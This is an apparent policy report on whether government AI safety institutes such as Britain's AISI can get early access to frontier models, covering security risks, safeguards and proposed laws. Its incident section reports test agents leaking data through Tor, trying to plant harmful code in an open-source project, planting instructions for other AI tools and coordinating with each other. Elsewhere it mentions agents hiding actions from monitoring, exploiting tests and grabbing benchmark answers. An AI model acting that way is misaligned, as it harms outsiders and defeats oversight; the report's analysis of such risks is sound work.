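Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after AISI published its criticism of Mythos 5. Despite the timing, this is unlikely to have been retaliation, because Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had the model. But a tester that needs a developer's consent for access has to consider the possibility of retaliation each time it writes something the developer may dislike.

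AISI has accepted poor access terms, including about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unfinished test of Fable 5, but it said publicly that the results were preliminary or interim. Its minister, Narayan, was less forthcoming. He defended the Fable 5 evaluations as "pretty full" when Maynard raised the compressed testing window, and he didn't ask companies for more time.

There is stronger evidence that AISI and ministers stay silent about refusals. The public learned from what Google told Time that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times. Neither AISI nor a minister announced either case first. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In October, Narayan spoke of the government's work to "retain access", although AISI had already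 missed at least one major model. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

Dependence on the companies is only one possible reason for the government's silence. Ministers also had to preserve good relations with Washington, and companies have legitimate secrets before a launch. Much of the silence came from ministers and their press offices, who may be more cautious than AISI's scientists. Even so, any company that refuses access benefits, because the government doesn't normally publicise refusals.

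AISI's dealings with Parliament give weaker evidence. The delay of almost two months that Byrne complained about could reflect reluctance to discuss access in front of MPs, but it could equally reflect ordinary disorder, since the government moved AISI to another department during those weeks. De Zoete then told the committee plainly that AISI had not had Mythos 5.1. That counts against the idea that AISI was hiding this, though the news was already out.

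### Buying, downloading and borrowing

The opposing case is that early access matters less than governments claim, because testers can instead buy access on release day, study open-weight models, or use the results of private testers and allied institutes.

Buying access works well for testing safeguards, because a tester has to attack them in the form that customers get. It works less well for measuring ability, because a customer can't switch off the refusals and filters. AISI can partly overcome this by jailbreaking the model. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester with a working jailbreak and an ordinary account gets some of what a helpful-only model would provide. But the developer may block the method or ban the account, and a jailbreak that works for single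 questions may fail on long tasks, as happened at first with Fable 5.

An institute with only a purchased account also can't examine models a company hasn't released, and data on those models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic had reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, with data on unreleased models, put the figure at 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

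Open-weight models allow deeper study than any company is publicly known to have allowed AISI on its closed models. A tester can retrain them, read their activations and repeat experiments indefinitely. They are also cheaper to use. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

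AISI measured how close these models were to the frontier by finding the closed model that each one matched. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. AISI regarded the network result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

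Open models trail closed ones by an estimated four to seven months, so an institute that could study only open-weight models would have a fairly recent picture of AI hacking. But if the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 to four months, the best closed models could handle tasks two to nearly four times as long as any the institute had seen a model complete.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the closed models they matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI said the result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps those two models made. The estimate also covers only hacking, so the gap for biology or deceptive behaviour could be quite different. A joint test with CAISI in July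 found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

Private testers can sometimes see more than AISI does. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and according to Infobae, METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The public had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. METR also receives access and computing credit from the companies it studies, so relying on it instead of AISI would still mean relying on a tester that needs their goodwill. METR says it has a partnership with AISI, so it could pass on whatever it is free to share, but it can't run classified weapons tests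 on its own.

An institute that lacks access to a model may not be able to rely on getting it through an allied institute, though that seems the most natural substitute. Britain and the United States said in their April 2024 agreement that their institutes would share access to models and test them jointly. But the White House's request of September 2026 suggests that the agreement doesn't guarantee Britain a model just because the Americans have it.

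CAISI could still pass on results, and FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits it with consistently rigorous evaluations. But American officials would choose what to share and when, and their tests would address American concerns first. A British minister would have to defend decisions using evidence that British testers hadn't seen.

When a model is on general sale, these substitutes together can give an institute much of what it needs within a few weeks of release. They work much less well for a limited release, where a tester can't buy or download the model and private or allied testers need someone's permission to share what they know. Developers tend to restrict a release when they think the model is too dangerous for the public, so the substitutes are weakest for the models that governments have most reason to test.

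## Why do companies and governments hold access back, and can it be given safely?

In spring 2024, two executives told Politico why early government testing was harder than ministers had suggested. Jack Clark of Anthropic doubted that it was practical. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Companies have since also worried about theft and leaks, and in 2026 the US government gave its own national security reason for holding access back.

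### Theft and trade secrets

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run it indefinitely without safeguards. How much a tester adds to that risk depends mainly on whether the tester ever holds a copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, reports that Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 without properly restricting access to the files. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

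That is a good reason not to hand out copies, but government testers of closed models haven't needed them, because they can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The more realistic danger is that someone steals a tester's login and uses a helpful-only model until the developer notices. The thief wouldn't have a copy of the model, but could get a lot of hacking help from it in a weekend.

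Some trade secrets can leak through an interface. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words. The model calculates the scores for all possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough full sets of scores can work out how long that list is, which reveals part of the model's design. A developer could make this much harder by returning log-probabilities only for answers that the tester supplies, and the tester would lose little.

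A competitor can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through mass automated queries. But DeepSeek would have needed only the interface that OpenAI sells to customers, so denying a government institute access does little to prevent distillation.

It is harder to stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The fear is reasonable, since testers and developers recruit from the same small pool of experts, but it applies mostly to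 evaluators who read internal code and documents rather than those who only run tests on a model.

### Leaks about safeguards

An institute that tests safeguards well accumulates a record of working attacks. If it leaked, anyone could use them until the developer repaired its defences. Some repairs take a day, but one required Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Testers who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learn even more that would help an attacker.

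But a flaw exists whether or not a government tester finds it. A company that shares details of its safeguards is betting that the tester is less likely to leak them than an attacker is to find the same flaw independently. OpenAI and Anthropic both made that bet in 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that frontier development "must happen in close collaboration with allied governments". This was partly public relations, but the company had also given AISI prototype safeguards, and a leak would have hurt it.

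Charnock and colleagues infer from such voluntary cooperation that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. The inference holds for the kinds of access companies already grant, but it doesn't show that companies would gain from giving access to a model's internal workings, which they have mostly declined to do.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to match kinds of access to kinds of risk. They drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere, through separate consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models and private evaluators, not government regulators, so it does not assess AISI's security.

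The experts identified seven risks. Two involve copying a model, either by stealing it or by learning enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one ("capability reconstruction"). An attacker might also tamper with the model or get round its safeguards. The other three are ordinary security failures: accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and accounts that still work after the test has ended. The study treats the use of a model to do harm as a possible outcome of these failures.

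The resulting Access–Risk Matrix rates each combination of access and risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix. A dash means the experts thought the risk did not apply.

| What the tester can do or see | Theft | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
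|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that permission to change a model carries the most risk overall, while queries and evaluation results carry the least. But changing the model through fine-tuning is the deeper access that an institute worried about hacking or biological weapons most needs. The ratings also don't account for protections, which the study lists separately. If the developer lets the tester fine-tune an isolated copy and then deletes that copy, tampering can't reach customers. The high rating is therefore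 a better argument for using a separate copy than for refusing access.

The high rating for getting round safeguards with plain queries should also be read with care, because the matrix doesn't measure how much risk a tester adds, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to admit one. Once a model is on sale, every customer can send it queries, so a tester who does the same adds almost no risk.

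The ratings are also based on expert judgement, not incident rates. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. They illustrate each risk with real cases, but none involves a government institute leaking a developer's secrets. This is mildly reassuring, though few institutes have had deep access for long, and a company might not publicise a leak.

### Release dates, staff time and too many governments

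A company that expects a rival to launch next month doesn't want to wait for a government. But an outside test needn't delay a launch if it runs alongside the company's own final checks. Delay becomes likely when the tester finds a serious problem, which is the purpose of the test, or when the company finishes the model too late for anyone to test it before the planned launch. Avoiding late completion is largely a matter of planning. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a leading company can survive a missed launch date when it thinks the reason is good enough.

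The shortage of staff time is harder to fix. Someone has to set up accounts, explain the filters, answer questions and fix the interface when it breaks. Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may be too busy to do this. The engineers who understand the safeguards best are probably also finishing them before launch. The paper suggests appointing a single liaison for each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch each time. Both should help, but they don't increase the number of safeguard engineers.

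Companies still complain, as Clegg did, about separate tests in many countries. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between AISI's tests and CAISI's. If all ten members of the international network wanted 20 business days with each model, one after another, testing would take 200 business days, or about nine months. If they all tested at once, it would take 20 business days, but the company would have to support ten sets of testers at the same time.

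So far, though, demand has been much smaller. AISI and CAISI ran almost all the publicly known government tests before release, some of them jointly. AISI said in 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, which excludes most releases. Clegg's objection is a good argument for coordinating before more governments ask for access, but a weak explanation for why a company would refuse the second government to ask.

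### When a test harms outsiders

Testers might leak confidential information. In summer 2026, AISI discovered that a test could also hurt people who weren't involved in it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, then found that agents in ten runs had gone beyond their task. Agents had tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, sent files to strangers, and planted instructions for other AI tools to find. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

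A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. But it admitted that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and left the cyber filters off, so they did not break out of a sealed system. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It had accepted these risks for earlier models and, by its own account, failed to reconsider them quickly enough as the models improved.

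Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but the runs weren't independent, since some agents picked up what others had left behind. AISI said it couldn't tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. On 1 October the AI Security Institute announced that it had made them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing:

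- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach. AISI already had such controls on its other evaluations.
- Monitoring during a run can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Evaluation designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

The pause lasted about two months, a long time in a year when new frontier models appeared every few weeks. The controls could also make tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. But they don't seem to have seriously hindered the work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so AISI probably ran it on Zero Energy under the new rules, and still got its most striking hacking result.

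The incident does not justify keeping models from government testers, because it does not show that AISI is clearly more careless than the developers. The developers had similar failures at about the same time. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents had exploited weaknesses in a test environment and taken benchmark answers from the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

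Anthropic's figure of three in 141,000 isn't comparable with AISI's ten in 122. Anthropic counted successful intrusions, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts, and AISI's figure comes from one unusually permissive exercise. A company could fairly require live monitoring before it gives an institute a model with the filters off, but it should then monitor its own tests to the same standard.

### Should the home government go first?

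The White House said its September 2026 request was meant to secure American systems before partners got the models. The request had little to do with the security of AISI's laboratory.

There are sensible reasons to limit early access. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, and a government with early access can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers find them. Britain's experience suggests that this advantage is real. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that staff at internal events run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, which they then patched. Each additional government with access also adds accounts that could be stolen.

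But letting a few dozen AISI testers use a model through an interface doesn't spread it or put it on the market. The American case for making them wait has to rest on a narrower concern. One such concern could be that AISI passes its findings to British security agencies, and a state may not want even a close ally to learn about weaknesses in its systems before it has fixed them. That is a coherent worry between intelligence services, but no American official has publicly given it as the reason.

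How long the head start needs to be depends on how quickly the government can fix weaknesses. If American agencies can fix them in eight days, as the British monitoring service now does, a week or two alone with the model would be useful and AISI could still have access before launch. If they need 50 days, as the British service once did, the head start would use up any normal testing period and continue past the release.

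In reply, a spokesperson for Britain's AISI told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British and American organisations run much of the same software and connect to each other's networks. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and then look for anyone who hasn't installed the fix. An ally that gets no warning may therefore become an easier target while the home government fixes its own systems. British companies have reason to worry. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the network in the Zero Energy test may be better protected than many real ones.

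Testing in sequence also wastes time. Suppose a company makes a model available four weeks before launch and the American review takes three. AISI then gets one week, but it would get all four if the two reviews ran in parallel. The company would have to launch three weeks later to give AISI the EU code's 20 business days after the American review. As a compromise, the company could give American agencies the first week alone and let AISI join them for the other three. The American government would keep a head start on its most urgent repairs, and AISI would have time to repeat a failed test.

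Home-government-first review also permanently disadvantages other governments. AISI would be second in line for every leading Western model because, as The Indian Express noted in October, Britain isn't home to any major AI developer (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted 17 days between the report of the request and the restoration of access, and concluded that AISI could no longer take privileged access for granted.

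A short head start with a fixed end seems defensible for a model with unusual hacking ability. A head start that has no published time limit, or that covers every new model whatever its abilities, is much harder to justify.

### Keeping the weights with the developer

Most of the companies' security worries have workable solutions, though each has drawbacks for the developer or the tester. The need for these solutions is growing. Participants at an event described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* thought that access through an ordinary interface was no longer enough, partly because models can detect when they are being tested.

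The simplest way to give access safely is through a better interface. The tester sends the developer's server a prompt, a set of examples for fine-tuning or a request for activations from part of the network. The server runs the request and returns only the result, so the tester can study the model's internals without holding the weights. But the developer has to build and maintain the interface, and the tester can make only the requests it supports.

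Testing through an interface also exposes the tester's secrets to the company. If AISI asks about a little-known step in making a nerve agent, the question may be sensitive, and a developer that logs the questions could train its next model to pass the test. This is why the "logging-free access" that British officials described in 2023 matters, but the tester must still trust that the company isn't keeping logs.

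Secure enclaves could, in principle, let an institute test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. An enclave is a part of a computer's hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads an encrypted model and the institute loads an encrypted test. Each side checks a cryptographic statement of which program is running. The enclave then decrypts the model and the test inside protected memory and releases only the agreed results.

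According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to become easier to run and more efficient for very large computations, and current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit a fixed test better than an open-ended search. A red-teamer who reads a strange answer and wants to try something else can't do much if the two sides agreed in advance that only a score would leave the enclave. For now, enclaves look most promising for short classified tests with known questions.

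### Bringing the testers to the model

Another option is for testers to work in the developer's building. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the premises. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

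In three weeks they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring, and a possible way for its coding agents to escape their security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

This is good evidence that a company can open its internal systems to outsiders under tight physical control and learn something useful. But the arrangement limited the evaluators' independence. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The arrangement would be harder for a government institute, which could hardly bring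 classified material about weapons into a company's office and work on the company's laptops.

Ordinary security measures reduce the risk from stolen accounts wherever the testers work. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and checks for dormant accounts once a test is over. They cite a 2025 case in which thieves stole access tokens for a trusted AI chatbot and used them to take large volumes of data from its customers' systems. Tokens that expired after a few hours would have been much less useful to the thieves. Hurel and colleagues also propose assessing an evaluator's own security before granting access, which seems fair if the developer applies a published standard and can't use the assessment as an excuse for delay.

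Developers can also vet staff and give each tester access only to what the job requires. Charnock and colleagues add separation of duties, in which no single person holds all the sensitive permissions. These measures are cheap compared with enclaves, but they have drawbacks. Clearance excludes some good researchers, and an account that expires in the middle of a 40-hour run can ruin it. Dividing permissions can also stop the person who notices an odd result from seeing the information that would explain it.

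### Sharing the work between institutes

Joint testing addresses Clegg's complaint more directly than any security measure. Two institutes can agree on one set of terms, ask the developer one set of questions and divide the tests, as AISI and CAISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The company then has to support only one exercise, and each government still has people who have used the model. However, the institutes have to coordinate their schedules, and joint testing ends if either government withdraws.

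It would take less work for one institute to accept another's results without testing the model itself. Nine of the network's ten members could then leave a particular test to the tenth. They would first need to know that a test gives the same result whichever institute runs it. Shared software helps, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. But institutes using the same software may still differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities. Members of the network ran joint tests of AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and AISI on cybersecurity, mainly to find out what can go wrong with the testing methods.

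Institutes could check how well their results agree, without any company's permission, by testing the same publicly available models and comparing scores. Where the scores match closely, one institute could reasonably rely on another for routine measurements of an unreleased model. Each would have good reason to keep its own early access for tests that depend on national secrets or whose findings its ministers would have to act on within days.

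## Would a legal right to access solve the problem?

Secure interfaces and vetted testers make a model safer to share, but its developer can still decline to share it. A law could require access, but as of December 2026 no such law exists for AISI or CAISI. The European Commission has a right to test frontier models, though that right probably begins only when a model reaches the European market.

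### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government used its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, to say it would seek to legislate to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), press reports suggested that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length public body.

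Making AISI an arm's-length body with a statutory footing would give it a separate legal existence and some protection from ministers. It would not give AISI any power over companies unless the same law required them to hand over their models.

Neither change has happened. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) criticised the government for producing neither a bill nor a consultation in the 20 months after the promise. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. In a written answer headed *AI Security Institute*, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and didn't mention AISI. Her approach could work for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but an unreleased frontier model has no point of use yet, so no existing regulator is responsible for it.

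Ministers have since sounded more willing to legislate. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would look at compulsory testing before deployment if regulation seemed the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

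The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords that autumn, comes closest to a bill that could create a legal right to access. The government wants to use it to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Even if the Lords accepted them, the government could use its Commons majority to remove them. A separate private member's bill would ban the development of superintelligence, but it lacks government support and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, is unlikely to make much progress.

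The most developed British plan comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would require developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", the Society for Computers and Law reported. A new regulator could order independent checks, pause dangerous training and block launches. Ministers are free to reject the committee's recommendation.

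### The European right starts late

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough to establish this. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, demand access through an interface or by other technical means, and ask for source code.

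These powers and the related fines have applied since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it.

The Act lets the Commission demand deeper access than AISI can insist on, but probably later than AISI usually gets it by asking. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, which most naturally means that the Commission can't demand access to an unreleased model. This is arguable, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, and that can happen before release. But the duty to notify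 does not itself require the developer to let the Commission test the model.

The EU's code of practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign it agree to report on a model's risks by the time they release it, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators beforehand. But the company chooses the evaluators, and it can go without them if the model is no riskier than one already assessed or if it can't find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The European system therefore gives the regulator a binding right to access after release, but relies on a softer commitment to private testing before it. AISI, a government body, can test some models before release, but only when companies agree.

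### American plans rely mostly on private testers

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. The Accord names no government auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

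In early December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

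An auditor who examines a company's controls may learn things that no amount of prompting would reveal. But the Accord gives CAISI no right to access a model and does not require testing before launch. The June executive order comes closer to providing early access. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, but it is also voluntary.

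The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a stricter plan now before the US House of Representatives, would create private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could demand timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. A developer that refused could face a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order. The verifier would have to record any significant limit on its access in its report.

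The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, which improves on testing timed to the public launch. But it doesn't require a company to delay a launch until the model has been tested. The verifier must report at least every six months, so a company that released a model every two months could release three between reports. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, which might fill the gap if officials knew a launch was coming.

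After a bad result, the developer would first have 14 days to respond to recommended repairs. If the verifier found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. AISI's worrying but unfinished test of Fable 5, for example, would not clearly have met the bill's threshold.

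Five representatives from both parties sponsor the bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed as pending in committee. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the wider package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the bill passed quickly, testing wouldn't start soon, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers could have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the duty might not take effect until mid-2028.

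### What Anthropic has proposed

In October, Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies periodically. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce couldn't suspend a model without persuading a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could act in its place.

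Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's requirement to go before a judge is a sensible reaction to the June export directive, but it would make government tests less useful, because a tester with troubling but incomplete evidence would have to convince a court that disaster was close.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The embedded evaluators would work inside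 the companies with the same kind of access as employees. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety.

The mention of state agencies matters most for government institutes, since Anthropic's October draft and the FRONTIER Act both leave the testing to private bodies. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden state rules on audits and risk disclosure. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think even the November plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

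### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. Only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Virginia has told officials to study the idea. An audit requirement gives a private auditor access but doesn't give a state agency the right to run its own tests, and no state appears to have claimed that right.

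The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating a legal right to access. It would bar them from imposing new duties on developers in this area, expressly including a duty to provide a model or its weights for outside evaluation. States would still control what their own governments buy.

The table compares the main arrangements. Only the European one is law.

| Arrangement | Who tests, and when | Depth of access | After a refusal | After a bad result |
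|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK practice | AISI, before and after release | Whatever each company agrees to | No penalty | The developer decides |
| UK committee's plan | Independent evaluators, during development and before deployment | "Meaningful" | The regulator could compel a check | The regulator could pause training or prohibit a launch |
| EU, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts, probably only after release | Interface, other technical means, source code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
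| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company, with no fixed date before launch | The company's controls and monitoring | No legal penalty | A board committee oversees repairs |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private verifier, with reports at least every six months | Records, staff and systems | Fine of up to $1 million a day | Commerce could suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, periodically | Not reported in detail | No penalty reported | A judge could suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |
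| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Employee-like, for embedded evaluators | No penalty reported | The government could block training or deployment |

### What a right would change

The clearest benefit of a legal right is that an institute could criticise a company without worrying about losing access to its next model. A right would also cover companies that have never publicly agreed to early testing. At present, waiting three weeks for AISI puts a developer at a disadvantage to less cooperative rivals. Amodei made a similar point about the Accord, arguing that one company backing out of its promises is enough to put the public at risk.

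A legal right to access would be worth little unless it also guaranteed time for testing. If the law only required access "before release", a company could comply by giving AISI the model the day before launch. A useful law would set a minimum number of days between delivering a testable version and launching it, and would specify which later changes restart that period.

The penalty also has to matter to a very large company. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's top rate of $1 million a day, the fine for a single violation would take more than four years to reach that sum. A company in a close race might regard the daily fine as a cost of launching on time. The bill also allows a court order, which is probably the stronger threat.

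The law would have to specify the depth of access too, because companies may give only the minimum. A company could comply by providing a working login and answering each question literally. Much of the best work so far depended on things that are hard to require by law, such as OpenAI's weekly meetings with AISI. Wording such as "reasonably necessary" helps, but it could lead to a dispute about what is necessary, and the launch date may pass before anyone settles it.

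That is a reason to keep the voluntary arrangement and hold the legal right in reserve. Article 92 already works somewhat like this, since the AI Office can begin a structured dialogue with a developer before it formally requests access. A company that knows a formal request may follow has more reason to cooperate from the start.

### Should AISI be a partner or a regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to make AISI independent but not a regulator. It compared AISI to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are respected for their technical work and don't regulate anyone. It argued that companies cooperate with such a body, and that regulatory powers would threaten that trust. An engineer who might casually mention a weakness to a fellow researcher will hesitate if that researcher can stop the launch.

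The paper, published in September 2024, described the security risks from frontier models as limited and said they did not justify restrictive rules. The Zero Energy results have since made that view outdated. But the paper's argument about trust doesn't depend on the risk being small, and it deserves an answer.

Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. This is better than giving all three jobs to AISI, but it may preserve less trust than the committee hopes. If the regulator relies on AISI's findings to block a launch, a company has the same reason to be careful around AISI as around the regulator.

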